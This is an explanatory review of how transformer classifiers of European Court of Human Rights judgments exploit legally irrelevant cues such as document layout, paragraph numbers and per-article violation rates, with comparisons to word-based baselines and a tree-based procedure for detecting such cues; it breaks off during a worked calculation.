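# Shortcut learning in transformer classifiers of court judgments: simple predictors, adversarial deconfounding and agreement with legal experts

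## What do legal outcome classifiers predict, and what counts as a shortcut?

Legal judgment prediction means classifying the outcome of a court case from a written description of its facts. *LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021) lists attempts for courts in China, the United States, France, Turkey, Switzerland and several other countries. Much of the work in English concerns the European Court of Human Rights. *The Judge Variable* (2025) traces this work back to 2016, when Aletras and colleagues reported 79% accuracy on 584 cases with a support vector machine, a comparatively simple classifier. Critics found the sample too small, and later researchers moved to thousands of cases and to neural networks. *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019) suggests that lawyers could use such classifiers to estimate a client's chances, and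 that scholars could use them to check whether a court's decisions correlate with biases.

A court reaches its outcome by hearing arguments, deciding which rules apply and applying them to the facts. A classifier instead learns whichever features of the text correlate with the label, so it may score well by relying on features that no lawyer would accept as reasons for the outcome.

### A case before the European Court of Human Rights

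The Court hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty in force since 1953. Almost all applications come from individuals. In an invented example, police officers arrest Ms K at a demonstration, hold her overnight and beat her during questioning. A prosecutor closes her complaint without interviewing the officers. In her application to the Court, she alleges violations of Article 3 of the Convention, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, and Article 5, which protects liberty. Her choice of articles matters because the judges rule on the articles that the applicant puts forward.

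The application must first be admissible. According to *The ECHR in 50 questions*, the European Court of Human Rights' own guide, the main conditions are that Ms K. has taken her case through the national courts up to the highest level, applies within four months of the last national decision, and has suffered a significant disadvantage. Some grounds for rejection go beyond procedure. The Court's *Practical Guide on Admissibility Criteria* (2026) includes "manifestly ill-founded" complaints, among them those where it is already clear that there was no violation. "Inadmissible" therefore covers both procedural and substantive rejections, and does not mean the same as "no violation".

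Most applications to the European Court of Human Rights end without a judgment. Of the 38,573 that the Court decided in 2025, it declared 31,562 inadmissible or struck them out (European Court of Human Rights, *Analysis of statistics 2025*, 2026). The other 7,011 led to 914 judgments, because the Court often joins similar applications. It found at least one violation in 816 of those judgments, or 89% (Council of Europe, *The European Court of Human Rights publishes its annual report*, 2026). Published judgments are therefore a heavily filtered sample of complaints, in which "violation" is the usual outcome.

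Suppose Ms K.'s application survives and the Court finds a violation of Article 3 but not of Article 5. The European Court of Human Rights' *Rules of Court* (2025) require the judgment to include an account of the procedure, the facts, a summary of the parties' submissions, the reasons in law and the operative provisions, which state the result. Researchers give the classifier only the facts. Court staff, not Ms K., draft this part during the proceedings and finalise it only after the judges have decided (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, 2022). The text may therefore carry traces of the outcome.

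### Four tasks and two datasets

Santosh and colleagues trained models on four tasks, which ask different things about the same facts.

| Task | Input | Correct output for Ms K. |
|---|---|---|
| Any-violation task | Facts | Violation |
| Allegation task | Facts | Articles 3 and 5 |
| Article-violation task | Facts | Article 3 |
| Violation-given-allegation task | Facts, plus the information that she alleged Articles 3 and 5 | Article 3 |

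The allegation task is close to sorting texts by topic. For example, a beating in a police station suggests Article 3, and a seized house suggests the protection of property. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) introduced the task in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* and considered it much easier than predicting the Court's decision, which depends heavily on precedent.

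The article-violation task requires a model both to identify the topic of a complaint and to judge whether there was a violation, so its score can overstate how well it judges. In the training data that Santosh and colleagues used, the Court found a violation in 85% of the cases in which the applicant alleged a breach of Article 6, the right to a fair trial. The rate was 87% for the protection of property but only 31% for the prohibition of discrimination. A classifier that recognises a fair-trial complaint and always answers "violated" will therefore usually be right without assessing the merits of the case. The violation-given-allegation task removes the need to identify the topic by supplying the allegations, which the judges also know.

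These tasks use two datasets of about 11,000 cases each, both drawn from HUDOC, the Court's public database. The any-violation task uses the 2019 dataset of Chalkidis and colleagues, which has 7,100 training cases, half of them with a violation, and 2,998 test cases from 2014 to 2018, 66% of them with a violation. Its non-violation class includes inadmissible applications. For the other three tasks, Santosh and colleagues used LexGLUE, a benchmark that Chalkidis and colleagues assembled from seven English legal datasets. Its European Court part contains only admissible cases and covers ten articles that depend on the facts of a case. These cases are split by date into 9,000 for training, from 2001 to 2016, 1,000 for development, and 1,000 for testing, from 2017 to 2019.

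### How a transformer processes a long judgment

A transformer is a neural network that represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector of numbers and adjusts that vector based on the surrounding tokens. BERT, a widely used early transformer, accepts at most 512 tokens, but the facts sections in the 2019 training set average 2,421 words. When Chalkidis and colleagues cut the facts off at this limit and used BERT to predict whether the court found any violation, it scored about the same as a model that gives every case the same answer.

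A hierarchical classifier addresses this problem by processing the text in pieces and then combining them. Santosh and colleagues built a version of this classifier.

1. A preprocessing program packs as many whole sentences as will fit into a packet of up to 512 tokens, then starts the next packet.
2. LEGAL-BERT, a BERT model trained on legal English, turns every token in a packet into a vector of 768 numbers.
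3. An attention layer merges the token vectors into one vector for the packet. It computes a weighted sum, a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ, where each h is a token vector and each a is a weight that the network has learned to assign.
4. A recurrent layer (a gated recurrent unit, or GRU) runs over the packet vectors in order, in both directions, so that each one comes to reflect its neighbours.
5. A second attention layer merges the packets into a single document vector, from which a small classifier computes the output: one probability for the any-violation task, ten for the others.

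In the violation-given-allegation task, the model appends ten digits to the document vector before the final step. For Ms K., the digits for Articles 3 and 5 are ones and the rest are zeros.

LEGAL-BERT has 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its developers first trained it to fill in hidden words in 12 gigabytes of legislation, contracts and court cases, including cases of the European Court of Human Rights. Researchers then fine-tune it, adjusting its parameters on cases with known outcomes. When a case is divided into packets, tokens in different packets cannot attend to one another directly. If one packet describes Ms K.'s injuries and a much later one describes the prosecutor's inaction, the model can combine the two passages only as compressed summaries.

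### F1, micro-F1 and macro-F1

Accuracy misleads when one answer is much more common than the other, so most of these studies report F1. The measure combines precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are right, with recall, the share of actual positives that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose ten test cases contain a violation of Article 3. A model predicts that violation in eight cases and is right in six of them. Its precision is 6/8 = 0.75, its recall is 6/10 = 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67.

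Macro-F1 and micro-F1 are two ways to combine the scores for several articles. Suppose a model makes 90 correct predictions, 10 false alarms and 10 misses for the common Article 6, for an F1 of 0.90. For the rare Article 9, which protects freedom of religion, it makes one correct prediction, one false alarm and three misses, for an F1 of 0.33. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two scores, 0.62. Micro-F1 is calculated from the pooled counts (91 correct, 11 false alarms, 13 misses) and comes to 0.88. A large gap between macro-F1 and micro-F1 usually means the model does well on common articles and poorly on rare ones.

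The any-violation task has two classes, "violation" and "non-violation". Always answering "violation" on the 2019 test set gives 66% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 39.7 out of 100, because the F1 for "non-violation" is zero. The hierarchical BERT of Chalkidis and colleagues reached a macro-F1 of 82.0. For the two tasks that predict violations of particular articles, Santosh and colleagues added a measure called hard-macro-F1. For each article, it counts as negatives only the cases in which the applicant alleged a breach of that article and the Court found none, so the score covers only articles that were in dispute.

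### What makes a cue a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classifies new pictures with the same arrangement almost perfectly. When the researchers change the positions, its performance drops to chance because it had learned location and ignored shape.

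For court cases, a shortcut has to be defined by reference to law, as a cue that predicts the label in the data but is not a legal reason for the outcome. This definition usually picks out the same cues as the general one, but they can differ. For example, if applicants win more often against one state than against others, year after year, a classifier that relies on that state's name may keep scoring well on future cases. It would still be using a shortcut, because the identity of the government is not a legal reason to find a violation. Judging whether a cue is legally relevant requires legal knowledge, and a specific cue that an expert has judged predictive but legally irrelevant is called a "distractor".

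Santosh and colleagues distinguish three origins of such cues. One is a confounder, a factor that influences both the text and the label. If Ms K.'s lawyer had missed the four-month deadline, the Court would have rejected her application. The delay would probably also have made the facts section shorter, since staff don't need a full account of a beating to dismiss a late complaint. Over many such cases, short texts become associated with the non-violation label, although length doesn't affect the outcome.

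In reverse causation, the outcome affects how the facts are written. If the judges have found against the state, whoever finalises the facts may describe the prosecutor's omissions at length, whereas if they had found for the state, the same section might have focused on the steps the prosecutor did take. Santosh and colleagues describe the Court as highlighting the failures or the efforts of national authorities in line with its result. This cue is awkward because the omissions are legally relevant in themselves, but the prominence they receive reveals the outcome.

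A word can correlate with an outcome by chance, without any mechanism linking them. Only about 80 of LexGLUE's 9,000 training cases involve an alleged breach of Article 9, and in such a small group the word "March" could easily appear more often in the cases that the state lost. Santosh and colleagues give the respondent state as an example of a spurious correlation, since applicants bring certain complaints mostly against a few governments. This example is harder to classify because the pattern is a lasting feature of the caseload, and poor prison conditions in one country could produce both real violations and a recognisable vocabulary. Santosh and colleagues use "deconfounding" broadly, to mean reducing a model's use of distractors of any origin.

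### Why an ordinary test does not expose shortcuts

*Knowledge is Power* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem in causal terms. Let C be the legally decisive information in a case, N everything else (writing style, demographic details), T the text and Y the judgment. C determines Y, while C and N together shape T. A lawyer would want the model to learn P(Y | C), the probability of a judgment given the decisive information. It learns P(Y | T) instead, and T also contains N. Of 25 patterns of dependence that a model could learn, Chen and colleagues count 11 that can bring the training error to zero, only one of which is the pattern the law prescribes.

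Accuracy on test cases from the same source cannot show which of these patterns a classifier has learned. Suppose the rule "short text, no violation; long text, violation" gives the right answer in 80% of the training cases. It will also be right in about 80% of test cases from the same pool, so its score will match that of a legal analysis that is right equally often. Exposing the rule requires cases where it gives the wrong answer, such as long texts without a violation. Both European Court datasets reserve later years for testing, which is stricter than a random split because the caseload changes over time. But this split will not expose a shortcut based on a drafting habit that Court staff kept up from one year to the next.

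A shortcut in image recognition is mainly a reliability problem, but in law some predictive facts are also forbidden grounds for a decision. The Convention prohibits discrimination in the enjoyment of the rights it protects, and Santosh and colleagues give the race of an accused person as an example of a fact that may predict an outcome but must not decide it. Chen and colleagues assume in their causal model that judges follow the law and that N has no effect on Y. When judges let a forbidden fact influence them, that fact helps cause the outcome, and a classifier that uses it will predict their decisions better. A tool that advises a court on the same basis will pass their bias on to new applicants.

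In 2019, Chalkidis and colleagues tested whether their classifiers depended on names. They replaced the named entities that their software recognised, such as people and places, with tags like LOCATION, then trained and tested new models. The macro-F1 of the hierarchical BERT fell from 82.0 to 80.1, and the word-based classifier and the two recurrent networks each lost less than one point. These small drops are only weak evidence that the original classifiers did not rely on names, because retraining shows how well a classifier can do without names, not how much the original one used them. A model can also infer from other details what a name would have revealed. Geirhos and colleagues recount that Amazon developed a hiring tool that favoured men, and that removing applicants' names did not help because the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges.

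## Which legally irrelevant cues were found in European Court of Human Rights data?

The strongest known cues are in the 2019 dataset for the any-violation task, and most of them come from how its training set was balanced. Chalkidis and colleagues included 3,551 cases with a violation and 3,549 without, so that models would not favour one answer. But judgments that find no violation are scarce, and Santosh and colleagues found that 2,608 of the 3,549 non-violation cases (73%) were inadmissible.

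An admissible case normally ends in a judgment and an inadmissible one in a shorter decision, and the two documents have different layouts. A classifier can therefore get most cases right by recognising the type of document. Santosh and colleagues measured several differences between the two classes in the training set:

| | Violation | Non-violation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 3,551 | 3,549 |
| Inadmissible cases | 0 | 2,608 |
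| Cases containing the word "represented" | 17% | 68% |
| Average first paragraph number | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Average number of sentences | 55 | 35 |

### The opening sentence

In a judgment, a section headed "Procedure" comes before the facts. In *Berrehab v. the Netherlands* (1988), which *Mining Legal Arguments in Court Decisions* (2022) reprints as a sample, this section begins at paragraph 1 by explaining how the case reached the Court. The section usually also gives the applicant's nationality and lawyer. Chalkidis and colleagues extracted only the facts, so the admissible cases in their dataset lack these details.

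Decisions on admissibility give the same details at the start of the facts section. For example, the facts in the European Court of Human Rights' *Application no. 34029/05 by Hung Phi TRAN against Norway* (2007) begin by identifying Mr Tran as a Vietnamese national, born in 1977, who "was represented before the Court by" a lawyer practising in Oslo. Santosh and colleagues found a sentence of this kind at the start of almost all the inadmissible cases and none of the admissible ones.

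The legal expert on the research team marked eight words as distractors for this task: "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph". The first six occur in the first three sentences of the Tran facts, and none of them bears on whether Norway breached the Convention.

Santosh and colleagues contradict themselves about which outcome the word "represented" predicts. Their text links it to violation (the positive class), but in their table it appears in 68% of non-violation cases and only 17% of violation cases. The table must be right, since the word is part of a formula used in inadmissible cases, all of which are labelled non-violation. Their experiment also supports the table, because trained neural models switched their prediction when the researchers inserted "represented" into the facts of violation cases. The paper gives no figure for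 how often this happened, so the size of the effect is unknown.

A program that answers "non-violation" whenever the word "represented" appears, and "violation" otherwise, would be right in about 68% of the 3,549 non-violation cases and 83% of the 3,551 violation cases. That is roughly 2,413 + 2,947 = 5,360 correct answers out of 7,100, or 75.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The formula also weakens the 2019 test in which Chalkidis and colleagues replaced names with tags. In a copy of the masked data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, the facts of *Panayi v. Cyprus*, an inadmissible case, still introduce the applicant as a "national", with a tag in place of the country. Another row keeps "represented", "lawyer" and "practising" around the tags. Masking hid the identities of the applicant and the lawyer but left the words that reveal the type of document. A model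 could therefore keep its score on the masked data without relying on names or legal substance.

### Paragraph numbers

The Court numbers the paragraphs of a judgment from the start of the Procedure section, which comes before the facts. The first paragraph number in the facts averages 6.1 in violation cases and 1.8 in non-violation cases. Santosh and colleagues explain that inadmissible cases have no Procedure section, and that some are so short that their paragraphs aren't numbered. For those, the researchers counted the first number as 0.

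The averages suggest that missing paragraph numbers were common. If the 941 admissible cases in the non-violation class also start at about 6, they contribute roughly 1.6 of the class average of 1.8. The inadmissible cases must then average well below 1, which is possible only if most of them have no paragraph numbers, as with the facts in the Tran decision.

Santosh and colleagues tested how far their baseline relied on paragraph numbers by training it on the original texts and then deleting the numbers from the test set only. Its macro-F1 fell from 81.23 to 51.16, barely above the 49.1 that Chalkidis and colleagues had measured for random guessing on the same test set. Deleting the numbers probably made judgments look like unnumbered decisions, which the model had learned to associate with "non-violation". The drop reflects that confusion as well as the loss of useful information, but it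 would have been smaller if the model had relied mainly on the events of a case.

A new model trained without the numbers, the cleaned baseline, scored 82.67, slightly more than the original. The numbers were therefore unnecessary for a high score, even though the first model depended on them. This score does not prove that the new model assessed the merits, because its training texts still contained the opening formula.

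### Length and respondent state

The facts of non-violation cases average 35 sentences, compared with 55 for violation cases. Much of this difference also comes from the inadmissible cases. The evidence that models use length is less direct than the evidence that they use paragraph numbers. Santosh and colleagues examined which tokens contributed most to the cleaned baseline's predictions and found high scores at the beginnings of sentences, which they took as a sign that the model was counting sentences. This is plausible, but they did not test it by lengthening or shortening texts while keeping the substance the same.

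They also found that the mix of respondent states differed between the two classes. Turkey, Russia and Italy accounted for about 40% of all the Court's judgments by the end of 2019, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Overview 1959-2019* (2020). A model may therefore learn to recognise a country and predict the usual result for that country.

A classifier can pick up on the country without seeing its name. In 2019, Chalkidis and colleagues displayed the attention weights of one of their networks on a case in which police officers had beaten the applicant for several hours. The network gave high weight to "concussion" and "bruises", which are relevant to the ban on inhuman treatment, but also to "Kharkiv", the city's district police station and its prosecutor's office. The researchers wrote that the place names "may be indications of bias", though attention weights are only weak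 evidence of what determines a prediction.

*FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) compared how well a classifier predicted the violated articles in European Court cases against different groups of states. Cases against Central and Eastern European states made up 80% of the training set. The classifier reached a macro-F1 of 70.2 on that group and 48.7 on cases against all other states. This disparity is serious for anyone who wants to use such a model, but it may have other causes than a country shortcut. The smaller group had only 1,776 training cases, and its mix of outcomes changed more between the training and test periods. Also, 57% of its test cases fell into the class that the model predicted worst, compared with 7% in the larger group. To isolate the effect of the country, researchers would have to change the respondent state in a text and keep everything else fixed.

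### Violation rates for each article

LexGLUE contains only admissible cases, so a classifier cannot gain from recognising inadmissible ones. It offers a different cue, the violation rate of each article. Santosh and colleagues calculated these rates for all ten articles in the 9,000 training cases:

| Article | Right or prohibition | Cases alleging a breach | Breach found, if alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
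| 2 | Life | 6.9% | 79.1% |
| 3 | Prohibition of torture | 19.3% | 75.0% |
| 5 | Liberty | 18.0% | 81.4% |
| 6 | Fair trial | 60.4% | 85.5% |
| 8 | Private and family life | 11.7% | 65.3% |
| 9 | Religion | 0.9% | 49.4% |
| 10 | Expression | 4.9% | 63.3% |
| 11 | Assembly and association | 1.8% | 66.7% |
| 14 | Prohibition of discrimination | 4.9% | 30.6% |
| Protocol 1, Article 1 | Property | 17.3% | 86.8% |

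A program that identified every allegation correctly and always answered "violated" would have a micro-F1 of about 87 and a macro-F1 of about 79 on the training cases. These scores are calculated from the table and allow for the few violations that nobody alleged. Violation rates may differ in the later test years, so the scores are not directly comparable with published test scores. But they show that a high score on the article-violation task can come largely from sorting cases by topic.

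Recognising the topic is a proper part of the task, unlike noticing a missing paragraph number, but a classifier takes a shortcut when it treats the topic as enough to predict the outcome. Santosh and colleagues recommend that researchers publish these conditional rates next to their scores, so that readers can see how much judging the merits could still improve predictions.

The expert rejected different words in LexGLUE than in the 2019 dataset. For the violation-given-allegation task, her list includes "february", "march", "november", "published", "letter" and "religious". She counted a word as legally relevant only if it could enter legal reasoning on its own. She rejected "religious" because the Court decides cases on religious freedom by criteria such as tolerance and pluralism, and because restrictions on religion can also fall under other articles. Another lawyer might disagree, since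 "religious" can help to identify the right at stake, unlike the name of a month. For the allegation task, she also rejected "detained", although complaints about liberty are usually about detention. Whether words like "religious" and "detained" count as shortcuts depends on the expert's standard, whereas the case against "represented" rests on how the dataset was built.

### How many of the non-violation labels were right?

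Removing the opening formula would hide the inadmissible cases without correcting their labels. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) audited the labels. They accepted that the Court had found no violation in only 652 (18%) of the 3,549 training cases labelled "non-violation" in the 2019 dataset.

| Part of the 2019 dataset | Labelled non-violation | Actual non-violation | Wholly inadmissible |
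|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3,549 | 652 | 2,612 |
| Development | 690 | 109 | 527 |
| Test | 1,024 | 382 | 631 |

They counted almost the same number of inadmissible training cases as Santosh and colleagues. They also found "implicit violations", cases in which the Court found a breach but the official conclusion did not match the keywords used to assign labels. For example, a conclusion might record only a financial award, which presupposes a violation. These cases were wrongly labelled as non-violations.

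Whether the inadmissible cases were mislabeled is more debatable. Chalkidis and colleagues defined the negative class as every case without a violation finding, and under that definition the labels were correct. Namazov and colleagues object that when the Court does not examine the merits, nobody can tell whether the state breached the Convention. This is clearly true of an application filed too late, but less clearly true of a manifestly ill-founded one. The label "non-violation" still combined two legal questions, and most of its examples concerned admissibility.

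Based on the audit, a perfect detector of inadmissible cases, which labelled the 631 wholly inadmissible test cases "non-violation" and all others "violation", would match the original labels in 87% of the 2,998 cases, with a macro-F1 of 83.6. The hierarchical BERT of Chalkidis and colleagues had a macro-F1 of 82.0. Its macro-averaged precision (90.4) and recall (79.3) were also similar to the detector's (91.7 and 80.8). BERT's scores therefore give no reason to think that it could tell a violation from a non-violation among admissible cases. They do not prove that it worked as an admissibility detector, because different errors can produce the same averages.

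The later dataset of Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, released in 2021, did much better in the same audit. Namazov and colleagues accepted 726 of its 762 non-violation training labels. Its weakness is that non-violation cases make up only about 8% of the 9,000 cases in the training set.

Namazov and colleagues then built a new dataset from about 390,000 HUDOC entries, up to December 2025, keeping the 89,000 that were in English and had usable metadata. With a legal expert, they drew up filters based on the Court's recorded conclusions. The filters exclude applications that the Court declared inadmissible, struck out of its list or found to be outside its jurisdiction, and cases in which it accepted a government's preliminary objection, even in part. The researchers also used phrases such as "finding of violation sufficient" to identify violations that the earlier keywords missed. They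 dropped cases in which the Court found the same article both violated and not violated, which can happen when a case concerns several provisions of that article.

This left 15,221 violation cases and only 1,573 non-violation cases. Namazov and colleagues therefore drew an equal number of violation cases, keeping the distribution of articles and years. A hierarchical LEGAL-BERT trained on this balanced subset reached an F1 of 0.77. It scored 0.83 on Article 8 cases and 0.76 on Article 6 cases. Article 6 cases made up about a third of the data but half of the errors.

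These results show that a classifier can find a predictive signal without inadmissible cases, but not that the signal is legally relevant. The sampling did not balance text length or respondent state, and the facts come from judgments that Court staff finalised after the outcome was known. In the same study, a legal expert found most of the passages behind the model's predictions unconvincing. The selection also removes many cases with mixed or procedural results, so the data are cleaner than the Court's real caseload.

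### Comparable cues in other courts

The most direct test outside Strasbourg concerns the Federal Supreme Court of Switzerland. The task is to predict whether it approves or dismisses an appeal from a lower court, which the facts usually name. That name may predict the result, but it is not a legal reason to allow an appeal. In *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction*, Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) therefore replaced the lower court's name with the names of other lower courts and left the rest of the text unchanged, which gave 1,127 altered texts in German, French and Italian.

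The court's name takes up about 7 words in a text of 350. Changing it moved the models' confidence by an average of roughly 1 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model, the language and the direction of the change. It also reversed up to about 5% of predictions in a given direction. Better prediction sometimes came with greater sensitivity to the name. For Italian, training one model on all three languages rather than Italian alone raised the macro-F1 from 67.8 to 70.6, but where a new name lowered confidence, the average drop rose from 1.6 to 6.1 points.

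Because only the court's name changes, this experiment gives better evidence of a shortcut than a difference in scores between groups. However, the substituted court may not fit the rest of the case, for instance if it sits in another region or handles another area of law, and this mismatch may cause some of the change in confidence. The effects are also much smaller than the collapse caused by removing paragraph numbers in the European Court data.

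For other courts, the evidence consists mainly of differences in performance between groups or lists of cues that models might use. In *FairLex*, Chalkidis and colleagues predicted the severity of crimes in Chinese cases and obtained a macro-F1 of 66.8 for courts in Beijing but 56.4 for those in Sichuan. As with the respondent states, one cannot tell from this gap which cues the model used. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) lists 65 labels for testing the fairness of large language models on Chinese cases, including the defendant's sex, ethnicity and education and the date and place of the crime. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues flagged 200 three-word phrases in UK Employment Tribunal data that may disclose the outcome, such as "respondents failed to".

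## How well do simple word-based predictors do, and what can they detect?

A program that only looks for words can find a cue like "represented" and use it to predict the judgment. Researchers use such simple predictors as baselines, to see how much a transformer adds, and as detectors, to pick out suspicious words for a lawyer to examine.

### Linear classifiers on LexGLUE

A linear classifier over words ignores word order and represents each text as a row of numbers, one for each word in its vocabulary. These numbers are usually TF-IDF weights. A word's weight is its frequency in the text multiplied by a factor that is larger for words found in fewer texts. "Applicant" occurs in nearly every case and gets a small factor, while "handcuffs" gets a larger one. For each article of the Convention, the classifier learns one coefficient per word. It multiplies each word's weight by its coefficient,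 adds the results and predicts the article if the total is above zero. A linear support vector machine (SVM) is a common way to learn the coefficients.

In LexGLUE, Chalkidis and colleagues compared an SVM trained on words and short phrases with LEGAL-BERT and other transformers. In *Linear Classifier*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) later trained a simpler SVM on single words, with and without an adjustment for rare labels.

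| Classifier | Article-violation task, micro-F1 / macro-F1 | Allegation task, micro-F1 / macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, words and phrases | 64.7 / 51.7 | 74.6 / 65.1 |
| LEGAL-BERT | 70.0 / 64.0 | 80.4 / 74.7 |
| SVM, single words | 64.0 / 53.1 | 72.8 / 63.9 |
| SVM, single words, adjusted cut-offs | 68.6 / 64.9 | 76.1 / 68.7 |

LEGAL-BERT beats the LexGLUE SVM by 5 to 6 points in micro-F1 and by 12.3 and 9.6 points in macro-F1. In another version of the LexGLUE results, the SVM scores one to three points lower. The macro-F1 gap is wider because the SVM does badly on rare articles such as Article 9. A classifier trained on few positive examples can make few mistakes by almost never predicting the article, but its recall is then close to zero.

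Clavié and Alphonsus (2021), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Baseline*, found the same pattern with their own SVM, which scored 66.3 in micro-F1 and 55.0 in macro-F1 on the article-violation task. They concluded that pre-training lets BERT models learn a label from fewer examples. Lin and colleagues found that much of the gap has a simpler explanation, because zero is a poor cut-off for the SVM's score on a rare article. Suppose ten test cases involve Article 9 and the SVM flags two cases, both correctly, for an F1 of 0.33. With the same coefficients but a lower cut-off, it flags twelve cases, seven correctly, and its F1 rises to 0.64.

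Choosing a separate cut-off for each article, by cross-validation on the training data, raised the single-word SVM's macro-F1 on the article-violation task from 53.1 to 64.9, slightly above LEGAL-BERT's 64.0. The comparison slightly favours the SVM, which was also trained on the 1,000 development cases, and LEGAL-BERT might improve with adjusted cut-offs too. On the allegation task, LEGAL-BERT still led by 6 points, so it probably extracts something there that single words and better cut-offs do not provide.

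Comparison with the baseline also revealed a badly configured transformer. When Lin and colleagues ran BERT in the usual way, on only the first 512 tokens of each case, it scored 61.9 in micro-F1 and 55.6 in macro-F1 on the article-violation task, well below the adjusted SVM. Splitting the texts into segments, as in LexGLUE, raised the scores to 70.2 and 63.7. Without a linear baseline, a practitioner might have accepted the first result as BERT's best. The SVM took about a minute to train on an ordinary processor, while LEGAL-BERT took almost four hours.

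Clavié and Alphonsus argue that transformers have an unusually small advantage over simpler classifiers in law. On four general-language benchmarks, BERT eliminated an average of 85% of the errors that SVMs made, but on six LexGLUE tasks the best BERT model eliminated only 18%. The contrast is probably exaggerated, since the general-language SVM scores come from a study of classifiers for small datasets. Clavié and Alphonsus suggest that the legal tasks may be too easy, that plain classification may not need a transformer's abilities, or that the models may not capture legal language. Shortcuts would fit the first explanation, because if a few words are enough to predict most labels, a model that represents language better has few errors left to correct.

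### Decision trees and an even simpler rule

XGBoost, another conventional method, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. In *Investigating the State-of-the-Art Performance and Explainability of Legal Judgment Prediction*, Bhambhoria, Dahan and Zhu (2021) compared it with Longformer, a transformer built for long texts. Longformer set a new record, but XGBoost performed comparably, and they attributed Longformer's improvement to spurious correlations. They also described XGBoost as free of such correlations, which is hard to accept as a general claim because a tree will use any word that separates the labels, whatever its legal meaning.

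Santosh and colleagues trained decision trees on European Court cases. Each tree had a depth of 3, so it classified a case by testing for at most three words. Before the researchers began removing words, the trees scored close to the BERT models. On the any-violation task, testing only for the word "represented" gives a macro-F1 of about 75 on the training cases. The cleaned baseline scored 82.67, but on the test cases, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that little of the transformer's score needs a legal explanation.

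The trees scored poorly on the violation-given-allegation task. An even simpler rule, which uses no words and predicts a violation for every alleged article, has a micro-F1 of about 87 on the training cases. The baseline transformer scored 77.42 on the later test cases. The rule would match that score if the Court found a violation for about 63% of the alleged articles in the test cases. Santosh and colleagues recommend comparing models with baselines that exploit known distractors, but they do not report this baseline.

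### What a near tie shows

When a word-based predictor almost matches a transformer, the transformer's score is no evidence that it understands the order of events or applies a legal test, because a model can score about as well without doing either. Similar scores also do not prove that the two models rely on the same words. If each is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, they may be right in the same 800 or have as few as 600 in common. Comparing their errors case by case would be more informative than comparing their averages, though even identical predictions could rest on different cues that occur together.

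If a transformer and a word-count model perform equally well, that doesn't prove that either uses a shortcut, since single words can be legally relevant. For example, "bruises" in a complaint about police violence is a good reason to consider Article 3. A transformer that clearly outperforms the word-count model may do so by using a shortcut that word counts don't capture, such as the layout of the document.

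Research on fact-checking shows how to test whether a model uses an available cue. In FEVER, a dataset of claims paired with evidence, a model must decide whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims alone. It was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a model that gives every claim the same answer, so the wording of the claims must contain cues. The researchers then wrote new claims and evidence in which every phrase occurred equally often with "supports" and "refutes". The accuracy of a BERT model that also saw the evidence fell from 86.2% on the ordinary cases with those two labels to 58.3% on the new ones. This drop is much stronger evidence that a model relies on cues than the success of the claim-only model.

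For court cases, such a test would mean rewriting facts sections of more than 2,000 words so that the outcome changes but the style does not. Santosh and colleagues have weaker evidence that their transformer and their trees used some of the same cues. Many of the tokens that contributed most to the cleaned baseline's predictions were also highly predictive in the trees, and their insertion test with "represented" also suggests shared cues. They do not report how large the overlap was.

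### How the detection procedure works

Santosh and colleagues used their trees mainly to find distractors that nobody had thought of in advance. The procedure has five steps.

1. A program splits each facts section into single words at the spaces.
2. It scores how strongly each word is associated with each label, and keeps the words whose scores stand out statistically.
3. It trains a decision tree of depth 3 to predict the label from these words. Such a tree has room for at most seven words.
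4. It records the words in the tree, removes them from the data and trains a new tree on what is left. It repeats this several times.
5. A legal expert sorts the recorded words into legally genuine and spurious ones.

The any-violation task has one series of trees, and the other tasks have one series for each article. In the violation-given-allegation task, each series compares cases in which the Court found a violation of the article with cases in which the applicant alleged a violation but the Court found none.

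The program builds trees repeatedly because a single tree leaves out words that duplicate one it already uses. For example, "represented" and "practising" usually occur in the same opening sentence of an inadmissible case. Once a tree has split the cases by "represented", "practising" adds almost no information, so the tree doesn't use it further down. When the program removes "represented", the next tree can use "practising" instead. A single larger tree would be more likely to fill its lower branches with weak words that happen to separate a few cases.

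On the any-violation task, the performance of successive trees fell steeply after the fifth round. The first five trees contain at most 35 words in total, so a few dozen words supplied most of the information shallow trees could use.

### Local mutual information, worked for "represented"

The score in step 2 is local mutual information (LMI). Without it, the trees might select words that occur in a handful of cases, all with the same outcome by chance. For a word t and a label y,

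LMI(t, y) = p(t, y) × log( p(t | y) / p(t) )

The logarithm compares how often the word occurs with this label to how often it occurs overall. It is positive if the word is more common with the label and negative if it is less common. The factor p(t, y), the share of the data in which the word and the label occur together, reduces the score of rare words.

Santosh and colleagues count occurrences of words and divide by the number of unique words in the training set. In the original version of Schuster and colleagues, the divisor is the number of all word and phrase occurrences. The example below simplifies both versions by counting documents instead. "Represented" appears in about 2,413 of the 3,549 non-violation cases and 604 of the 3,551 violation cases, which makes 3,017 of 7,100 overall. With natural logarithms:

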